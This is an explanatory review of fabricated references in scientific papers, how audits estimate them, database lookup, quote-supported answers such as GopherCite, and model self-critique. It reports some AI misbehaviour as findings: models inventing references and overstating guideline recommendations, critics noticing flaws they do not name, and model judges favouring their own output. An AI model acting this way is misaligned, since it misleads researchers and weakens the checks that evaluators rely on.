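By August 2025 the difference was 0.39% of references on arXiv (a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science), 0.21% on bioRxiv (its counterpart for biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN (which hosts social science and law). The total of 146,932 for 2025 is based on the assumption that the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the estimated fabrications in August 2025 came from PubMed Central and about a quarter from arXiv, although news of this audit tends to focus on arXiv.

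The *Lancet* audit also covered PubMed Central but found far fewer fabricated references. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 a few months later, about 27 times fewer. Part of the gap must come from fabricated references without a PubMed number, which the *Lancet* audit did not check. But the baseline method can also overcount, because if authors start to cite more material that the databases do not cover, the formula treats the increase as fabrication. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound and report that it held up under several alternative analyses. All three audits found a large increase in fabricated references, but the actual number remains uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

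The *PNAS* audit found the highest rate of fabricated references in physics (25.6 per 10,000 papers) and a lower one in computer science and AI (11.1), whereas Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. Computer scientists often cite conference papers and preprints without a DOI, so the *PNAS* audit may have missed many fabricated references in that field.

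Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few careless authors are responsible, because most of the increase came from papers with only a small share of unmatched references. In the *PNAS* audit, however, 27 papers contained more than a third of all the fabricated references. The findings are compatible because most affected papers have one or two fabricated references, while a few have so many that they make up much of the total.

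### What the audits leave open about cause

The audits found references to works that apparently don't exist, but none observed anyone using a language model, and such references predate ChatGPT. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. The rest probably copy the reference, along with any mistakes, from another paper. A fabricated reference in a 2026 paper may therefore have come from a chatbot its authors used or from a reference list they trusted.

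Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence that language models are responsible for fabricated references, but it is correlational. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of fabricated references rose with the estimated use of language models in writing. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the variation between subfields. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references. Authors in a hurry might polish their abstracts with a chatbot and copy references without checking them, which would produce the same pattern. On arXiv, authors who cited fabricated works had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, so inexperience could also play a part.

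The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although many researchers had started writing with language models in early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because AI search and automated research assistants arrived later. They cannot test this with their data, because a reference list does not record which tool produced it.

Researchers also cannot trace a fabricated reference by asking models to produce it again. In 50 of the 69 passages that Topaz and colleagues used, the missing reference was one they had already identified as fabricated in print. The models often invented a reference for the same place, but it was almost never the same one. The average similarity between the titles was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

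Language models are still the most likely main cause. In all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, the rate of unmatched references had been stable for years, then rose after ChatGPT appeared, and it is hard to think of anything else that changed in so many fields at once. The audits do not show how much of the rise came from direct use of models and how much from copying, or which models are responsible.

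### Why one test found 55% and another almost none

Topaz and colleagues published their figure of 55.4% in September 2026. In November, Queen and Zou (2026) reported in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references, though some other models still do. In a blog post about their results, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) puts the best models' rate of invented references at or near zero.

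Queen and Zou studied how long published findings about language models stay true. They repeated tests of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each finding. They counted a finding as expired if its trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by September 2026. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the 55% fabrication rate from 2023. Another 17 had weakened, among them hallucination in specialised fields and the invention of software package names. Eight persisted. Three had become stronger, including the tendency of model judges to prefer their own output, which is a problem for tests that use such judges. The work has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*.

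The two studies tested different models. Topaz and colleagues' 26 models date from March 2023 to May 2026 and include very small ones, such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4% of its references. Because their average covers this whole mixture, it doesn't describe any model that a researcher is likely to choose. The fabrication rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. Both models that Queen and Zou highlight are newer than all 26.

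The prompts also differed. Queen and Zou reused Walters and Wilder's requests for short literature reviews, which let a model choose what to cite, so it can keep to famous papers it has memorized well. Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular reference. For the 50 passages that had contained a fabricated reference in print, there may be no real paper that fits, in which case the model should decline, but few models did. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

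Access to search probably matters as well. Topaz and colleagues tested models without search, and warn that results may differ for models that have it. In Fan and colleagues' test, search had already made bad references much rarer. If any of the models in the retest could search, that would explain part of the difference.

The finding could also be labelled "expired" while the trend still stood at about one invented reference in nine, since a fifth of 55% is 11%.

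The two results are therefore compatible. The newest models seldom invent references when they can choose what to cite, while models from the first half of 2026 often did when asked to supply a reference from memory for a particular sentence. Authors ask for this when they have written a claim and want something to cite for it. Neither study tested the newest models on this task. Topaz and colleagues are withholding the passages, which could identify the papers with fabricated references, so other researchers can't simply repeat the test.

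Better models will not immediately rid the literature of fabricated references either. Topaz told *Nature* that such references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

### Looking references up

The obvious remedy is to search for each reference in a database. A program extracts the title, searches for it, and measures how similar the closest result is. Topaz and colleagues used a standard measure of similarity:

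similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both titles

Topaz and colleagues treated a title-similarity score of 0.90 or more as a possible match. Suppose a model cites "Tavorine for blood pressure in type 1 diabetes", but the only real paper is "Tavorine for blood pressure in type 2 diabetes". Each title has 46 characters and 45 of them match, so the score is 2 × 45 / 92 = 0.98. The program would accept a paper that does not exist. They therefore checked every possible match by hand. The opposite error occurs when a model rewords a real title so heavily that the search fails to find it.

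After finding the title, the program should check that the identifier leads to the same paper and compare the authors, journal and year with the database record. It is better still for the assistant to copy the whole record from the database, so that the model never writes the reference. Topaz and colleagues recommend this because their models so often named a real paper but made up its authors.

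Models still produce faulty references when they can search the web. Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search switched on, and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. *AI models fail at medical citations* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the problems were fabrications, or between 6 and 14 references in all. In 77% of the problem references, the PubMed number led to a different article. A program can catch this fault by comparing the cited title with the PubMed record. Yesil Science describes these references as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, which is a different fault.

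Shin and colleagues also tested an automated checker that uses a language model. On 270 references that experts had judged, it found 60 of the 62 with problems, including every fabrication and every wrong number, and wrongly flagged about 3 of the other 208. Nearly a quarter of those references had problems, but fabrications are much rarer in published papers. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, and the checker still wrongly flags 1.4% of sound ones, only about one in six flagged references will be a fabrication. An editor would have to check each flagged reference, but that is far less work than checking every reference.

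Many publishers now use software to detect fabricated references, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*, a German radio report. Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in 2025, estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation, which was not designed to check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

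arXiv has since introduced a one-year ban as a sanction. This may make authors more careful, but only if they expect arXiv to find the references, which requires the systematic lookup that moderation lacked. A ban also needs stronger evidence than an automatic flag. The experts in the *PNAS* audit did not confirm about one flag in seven, and an author may have copied a fabricated reference from another paper without using a language model at all.

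Lookup may also become less reliable as fabricated references spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for works that do not exist. Their method accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title, so it would accept a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied. A program can avoid this by accepting only records from a publisher or a library index, but it will then reject some real works that those sources do not cover.

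Even a perfect database cannot show whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. The tavorine trial would pass a lookup as a source for the statement about stroke, because the trial exists. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles, and harder to detect, because someone has to compare the claim with the paper's text.

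## Answers supported by word-for-word quotes

When an assistant cites a whole paper, the reader still has to find the sentence that supports the claim. Printing the supporting quote under the answer saves that search. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite at DeepMind to do this, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Rosati mentioned GopherCite when he doubted that such support ensures factuality. Its language model is long out of date, but newer systems still face most of the limits its developers described.

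### How GopherCite works

GopherCite is based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. It sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, gives the model one of the resulting pages, or as much of it as fits into about 4,000 tokens, and has the model write an answer. It repeats this with each page in turn, going through the pages several times to collect up to 64 candidate answers.

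Every answer consists of a claim, the title of the page, and a passage from the page, separated by special characters. Inside the quote, the program permits only tokens that continue a passage on the page. Suppose the page is the tavorine abstract and the quote so far is "In the present trial it fell by". The only permitted continuation is 4, even if the model gives 11 a higher probability. The claim can still contain 11, because the model can choose any token while it writes the claim.

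The claim comes before the quote, so the probability of the whole answer is:

P(claim, quote | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quote | claim, question, pages)

The model writes the claim first and then picks a passage to go with it. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the passage is the reason for the claim, and finding out whether the model used the passage requires a counterfactual check.

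No suitable training examples existed in this format, so the researchers showed Gopher a few, had it write tens of thousands more, and kept about 5,000 that paid raters considered good. After brief training on these, Gopher quoted perfectly about 75% of the time even without the restriction on tokens.

Raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the answer they preferred. A smaller model, the reward model, learned from 33,242 such pairs to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. In the standard method, the scores of answers A and B relate to the raters' choice as follows:

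P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model expects raters to prefer it 73% of the time.

GopherCite shows the user the candidate with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold, it displays "I don't know" instead. Developers can raise or lower the threshold to make the system abstain more or less often. Menick and colleagues also used the scores to train the language model, through reinforcement learning, to write answers that score higher.

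The researchers gave the reward model only the quote, not the rest of the page, so that it would score the same material as the raters. It therefore could not learn to penalise quotes whose meaning is different in context.

### Results before and after abstention

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on two filtered sets of questions, 115 from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, mostly with short factual answers. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

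| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, without reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| One answer, with reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 64 answers, without reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Best of several answers, with reinforcement learning | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |
| Answer and evidence chosen by people | 83.5% | – |

Ranking helped most. On Natural Questions, it raised the result by about 30 points without changing the model that wrote the answers. The best result is close to the human one, but the samples are small, with a margin of error of about six points either way.

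The choice of quote also greatly affects whether a correct answer passes. The researchers had a program pair each correct answer to Natural Questions with the sentence from the right Wikipedia article that best matched the words of the question and answer. Only 51.3% of these passed, compared with 83.5% when the same answers came with a paragraph that a person had chosen.

When GopherCite answered only the 70% of questions on which it scored highest, the share of good answers rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. For every 100 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

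| Questions | Good answers | Bad answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

By abstaining on some Natural Questions items, GopherCite avoided 13 bad answers but gave up 17 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a good answer gains one point and a bad one loses one, as in one version of the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, abstaining lowers the score from 60 to 56. If a bad answer loses three points, abstaining raises the score from 20 to 42. On ELI5, where more of the answers were bad, abstaining helps even with a one-point penalty.

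### Supported by a quote and still false

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that often lead people and models to repeat popular falsehoods. When Menick and colleagues showed raters GopherCite's answers to these questions along with the supporting quotes, the raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters compared the answers without quotes to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers (59.3 − 22.4) were therefore judged plausible and supported but not truthful.

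An answer can be supported by an exact quote and still be false. GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings", quoting a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, quoting a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both answers are reasonable readings of the quotes, but the first page describes an advertisement and the second describes a work of fiction.

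Quotes did not make the answers more truthful overall. Gopher without quotes was truthful more often (31.0%), partly because it gave more uninformative answers, which can count as truthful. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same without quotes (21.2%) as with them (22.2%).

GopherCite has little to quote in support of some true answers in TruthfulQA, because few web pages deny, for example, that Red Bull makes people grow wings. This may make TruthfulQA unusually hard for such a system, but research has a similar problem. If three trials of a drug found no effect and were never published, an assistant can quote only the trial that found one.

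### What an exact quote leaves open

Scientific papers contain many sentences that their authors do not assert, such as hypotheses and accounts of other people's claims. Suppose a paper on tavorine, also invented, includes this passage:

> An earlier study proposed that tavorine lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries. We measured arterial stiffness in 60 patients before and after treatment and found no change.

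A paper might say it has been proposed that tavorine lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries, then report measurements that count against the idea. An assistant could tell a researcher that tavorine works this way and quote only "tavorine lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries". A program would find these words in the paper, and an entailment classifier would probably approve the claim because the quoted words entail it. Quoting the whole sentence would show the reader the word "proposed", but not the measurements against the idea. An assistant should therefore quote whole sentences and let the reader open the surrounding paragraph.

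Similar errors occur in practice. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, studied Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, which answer questions with citations. One answer about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer correctly stated that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. According to the cited source, however, the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular mutations. An exact quote about patients' reasons would have misled readers just as much as the answer did.

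The wording of a question can also determine which evidence a reader gets. Wong and colleagues asked both systems why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. On a scale from 0 (no shared pages) to 1 (identical sets), the overlap between the two sets of cited pages averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. These products have changed since, but any assistant that searches for support for the user's premise can quote every page exactly and still leave out the evidence against that premise.

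An exact match rules out only the fault in the top row of this table:

| Fault | Tavorine example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The words are not in the source | The quote gives the main trial's result as 11 mmHg | Compare the quote with the source, which a program can do |
| The quote does not support the claim | The claim is about all adults, the quote only about those with diabetes | Compare the claim with the quote |
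| The quote means something else in context | The quote leaves out "an earlier study proposed" | Read the surrounding text |
| The source is unreliable | A third of the participants dropped out | Read the methods and results |
| Contrary evidence is missing | A larger trial found no effect | Search for other papers |

Some true claims have no suitable quote. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher, which no single passage is likely to state. The claim that no trial has tested tavorine in children has the same problem, unless a review mentions it. GopherCite could also attach only one quote to an answer, which is too few for a claim that compares several trials.

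### Newer ways to attach quotes

Quotes are still not the usual way to show sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on text generation with evidence, found that 62% of studies used in-line citations, which point to a source after each claim but don't have to show the supporting words. Developers have found several ways to make citations more precise.

One way to provide exact quotes is to number the sentences in the source. In *LongCite* (2024), the model cites the numbers of the sentences that support each statement. The software can then display the original sentences, so the model never has to copy them. Earlier systems divided documents into fixed-length blocks, which often cut sentences in half.

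Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared three ways of getting exact quotes from two small open models. They asked for exact quotes in the prompt, restricted the permitted tokens much as GopherCite does, or let the model write freely and then replaced each inexact quote with the most similar passage in the document. They measured similarity by the share of distinct words that two passages have in common:

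similarity = words in both passages / words in either passage

If a model misquotes the tavorine abstract as "In the present trial it fell by 11 mmHg more with tavorine than with placebo", 13 of the 15 distinct words match the real sentence. The similarity is 0.87, above the researchers' threshold of 0.7, so the program replaces the misquote with the real sentence, which has 4 instead of 11. If the claim above the quote also contains 11, it stays wrong, but the reader can now see that the claim and the quote disagree.

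The results on biomedical questions were mixed. Yeginbergen and colleagues scored, from 0 to 100, how well the cited documents and passages matched the ones that annotators had chosen. When they simply asked Qwen3-8B for exact quotes, it scored 58 on documents but only 6 on passages. The passage score rose to 17 with restricted tokens and 24 with replacement. For Gemma-3-12B, however, it fell from 29 to 21 with either method, so making quotes exact doesn't ensure that a model picks the right passage. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because a passage that differs from the annotators' choice loses points even if it supports the claim equally well. The models also favoured the earliest documents, with 81.8% of citations pointing to the first two of five.

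Larger models can usually quote exactly if the prompt asks them to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of four clinical guidelines, and asked for an exact quote after every claim. A program checked the wording of the quotes, and a model judge decided whether each quote supported every detail of its claim. The table shows the results for six of the models as percentages of all claims.

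| Model | Has an exact quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted its sources exactly, but the quotes fully supported only slightly more than a third of its claims. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week.

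The last column shows that most of the incomplete claims had support in the guidelines that the models had not quoted. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having a model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence. Claude Opus 5 had usually quoted too little of what it had read. It also wrote longer claims than GPT-5.4, which need more evidence, but it did worse on claims of similar length too. Prompting models to support every point helped most of them but did not close the gap.

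A rarer but more serious error was to state a recommendation more strongly than the quote did, for example by changing "should" to "must". Claude Opus 5 did this in 40 of the 645 claims for which it gave an exact quote, and GPT-5.4 did it in 14 of 527.

These figures depend heavily on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which judged the support, searched for the missing evidence and was also one of the models tested. Two of the paper's authors judged support in 70 of the same cases without knowing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it closely (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). The test was also fairly easy, because GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should nearly always have contained the answers.

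### Do quotes help readers catch errors?

Quotes make checking faster. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), GPT-4 answered questions by joining quotes together, then rewrote these answers more and more freely. People took over 40% longer to check a close paraphrase against its sources than to check the quoted version, and up to three times as long to check the freest answers. But they found the freer answers more useful, even though the citations in those answers supported fewer of the sentences. Highlighting can also save time. In *HoT* (2025), users spent nearly 25% less time checking answers to arithmetic and reading questions when the model highlighted the facts it relied on.

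Faster checking doesn't help if readers miss more errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested raters' accuracy at Google DeepMind. The raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were true, with varying amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The main results cover 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. Its own verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

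Unaided raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. With search results and exact quotes from web pages, they reached 73.3%. Search results without the quotes made no significant difference, so the quotes probably account for most of the gain. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, quotes raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with quotes and 61.5% without, a difference too small to mean much. Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped them even more when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

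Quotes no longer improved the raters' accuracy in a later round, when the raters had more practice and were better at the task without help. A researcher who checks papers for a living may therefore gain less from quotes than a beginner.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to a research assistant's. In the study, 162 people checked data that a model had extracted from three articles about conservation research, with errors planted in about 30% of the entries. Each person could consult either the full article, three passages from it, or a language model's explanation. A search program had picked the three passages that best matched the words of the extracted answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.

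| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgment | Judged correctly | Accepted as right | Planted errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be chance, but there was a large difference in how many errors people caught. People with passages caught about as many errors as people with the full article, and worked faster. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the passages did not always contain everything needed to confirm them. People with an explanation caught fewer than half of the errors. This was a severe test of explanations, because the model was prompted to justify the answer it was given, though some explanations still contradicted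 wrong answers.

For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species, people did best with the full text, although the difference between the full text and the passages was not statistically significant. The participants were also members of the public, who had less reason to be careful than a researcher preparing a review.

Many of the planted errors were easy to spot with the right passage. For instance, one entry placed a Scottish study in Alberta, which no passage from the article would have confirmed. An answer of 11 mmHg for the tavorine trial would be harder to catch, because a search for matching passages would find the sentence about the pilot study.

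## Models that criticise their own answers

A reader who sees the pilot-study sentence quoted beneath an answer of 11 mmHg still has to notice that the sentence describes the wrong study. A model could instead point this out in a critique, such as "The 11 mmHg comes from the pilot study, and the present trial found 4." The critique can go to a person, who decides whether to accept it, or back to the model, which revises its answer. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, list self-reflection among the components of AI research agents, so having the model revise its own answer is probably common. The evidence that this helps is much weaker than the evidence for giving the critique to a person.

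### Training a critic

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's language models to find flaws in summaries. They used topic-based summarisation, in which each summary covers one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the story is about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game, and the revised version did.

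The researchers collected their data in rounds. Paid labellers first wrote summaries on more than 6,000 topics from over 2,000 stories and articles, and a model learned to write similar ones. Labellers then checked the model's summaries for flaws, described any they found and wrote better versions. After more training, the model wrote its own critiques, and labellers judged whether these were helpful. The final models learned all these tasks together, so the same model wrote the summaries and criticised them.

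When asked for a critique, the model always produces one, even if the summary is perfect. The researchers therefore also had it answer whether the summary contained a flaw, and turned the probabilities of its two possible answers into a score:

flaw score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A similar score estimates whether a critique is helpful.

### Critiques for human readers

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot.

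Labellers who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for those who worked alone. To test whether labellers were accepting any complaint that sounded plausible, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had planted deliberate flaws to check the reports. Labellers had found 27% of the planted flaws alone and 45% with the model's help, each give or take about five points. That is an increase of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction gives it as 50%. About as many of the criticisms were valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), so the extra reports were about as sound as the others.

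The critiques are less impressive as a remedy for hallucination. Labellers who saw them still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws they reported were minor, and most concerned missing content, while reports of inaccuracies rose only modestly. The labellers were also told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so a researcher who reads the whole abstract may gain less from the critiques.

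Even so, critiques seem safer than explanations that defend an answer. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw such explanations missed most of the planted errors. A critique should make readers examine the answer more closely.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not name

Larger models wrote better summaries. Labellers found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries and less than 15% of the worst models'. The remaining flaws were harder to describe, but larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller ones did. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing, though the trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. People's critiques were still considerably more helpful than the best model's.

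A model may also detect that a summary is flawed without stating the flaw. It might give the tavorine summary with 11 mmHg a flaw score of 0.9, but criticise it only for leaving out the participants' ages. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first method kept the summary with the lower flaw score. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people judged how serious each criticism was, and the summary with the less serious criticism was kept. If the model included every flaw it detected in its critiques, the second method should have done at least as well as the first.

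On summaries, the models' written critiques did worse than their flaw scores, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. On the artificial tasks, critiques did worse than scores on logic puzzles but better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries may mean that a model has a specific objection it fails to express, or that its score rests on indirect clues, such as a writing style that often goes with poor summaries. Either way, it is a reason for a research assistant to show the reader a high flaw score even when the critique beside it is unconvincing.

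Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their summaries in response to critiques. The larger models improved their summaries this way, particularly when they wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Small models gained little or nothing, and did very badly when they couldn't keep the original summary.

It is unclear how much the critiques contributed to the improvement. When the model wrote eight summaries from scratch and kept the one with the lowest flaw score, the results were about as good. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked even better. A developer with a fixed amount of computation might therefore do as well by generating more answers and ranking them, as Menick and colleagues did with GopherCite.

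### Revision without new information

The models in that experiment had learned from tens of thousands of human examples, but most assistants that revise their own answers rely on a prompt alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again. They call this intrinsic self-correction because the model gets no outside feedback.

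Huang and colleagues used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions that require common sense (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), which the models answered without looking anything up. Earlier researchers had reported large gains on these tests, but their programs checked each answer against the answer key and had the model revise only the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues ran the tests with and without the key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with up to two rounds of revision.

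| Model | Test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The gains with the answer key mean little, because someone who already has the correct answers does not need the model. On CommonSenseQA, random guessing would do nearly as well. Each question has five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it then guessed at random among the options it had not tried, it would correct a quarter of these in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, raising its accuracy to 87.9%.

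Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row of the table. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, but the answers it changed went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, since the researchers gave GPT-4 only 200 questions from each of the first two tests and 100 from HotpotQA.

The wording of the review prompt matters too. One prompt for GPT-3.5 was "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. A more neutral prompt about whether the answer was correct avoided most of the harm but produced no gain. With it, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

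Huang and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by noting that a good prompt already gets the model's best answer to the question. Asking the model to review its answer adds no information about the question and may push the model away from that best answer.

Some apparent successes came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier study, a model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but only the review prompt made this requirement clear. The share of words used rose from 44% to 67% after review. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt and got 81.8% before any review. Applying the original review procedure then lowered the share to 75.1%.

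Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found the same faults in other well-known studies. They concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions and on general tasks, that models can correct their own answers through prompting alone. Models revise well when they get reliable feedback, but they struggle to produce it themselves.

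The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately, which is the idea behind claim-by-claim methods. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code. Search results can help too, but Kamoi and colleagues warn against comparing a revision that uses search with a first answer that didn't, because the comparison may show only that search helps. The same caution applies to research assistants such as OpenScholar, whose feedback loop can bring in further papers.

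None of Huang and colleagues' three tests gave the model a document to check its answer against. A model that has misreported the tavorine trial can reread the abstract, which gives the correct figure of 4 mmHg. Self-critique could therefore work better for summaries than for mathematics, and Kamoi and colleagues say it deserves more study in summarisation. Saunders and colleagues' results partly support this, although their models had special training. However, the model also had the abstract when it first answered, and if it confused the two studies then, it may do so again.

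### How correction can add errors

Even a critic that catches most errors can make an answer worse, because there are usually far more correct claims for it to spoil than wrong ones for it to fix. Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 claims, of which 5% are wrong. Its critic catches 60% of the wrong claims, and the revision fixes 70% of those. The critic also flags 5% of the correct claims, and the revision spoils half of these. (All these rates are invented.)

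| | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged by the critic | 30 | 47.5 |
| Changed by the revision | 21 fixed | 23.75 spoiled |

The revision removes 2.1 percentage points of error and adds about 2.4, so the error rate rises from 5% to just under 5.3%. In general, if e is the original error rate, c the share of errors caught, r the share of those repaired, f the share of correct claims flagged and s the share of those spoiled:

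new error rate = e − e × c × r + (1 − e) × f × s

The same critic would help a less accurate assistant. If 20% of the claims were wrong at the start, revision would remove 8.4 percentage points of error and add 2, leaving 13.6% wrong. At these rates, revision does harm when fewer than about 5.6% of the original claims are wrong. GPT-4 was in this range on the mathematics problems, where its error rate rose from 4.5% to 11%. But less accurate models do not necessarily benefit from revision, because they may also be worse critics. Llama-2 answered 62% of the mathematics problems correctly at first and 36.5% after two rounds.

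A false-flag rate of 5% is probably not too pessimistic, because even the best judge in *Averaging Bias* disagreed with a human annotator at least 10% of the time, counting both false flags and missed errors. A model that judges its own text may also catch fewer errors than an independent judge, since models increasingly prefer their own output.

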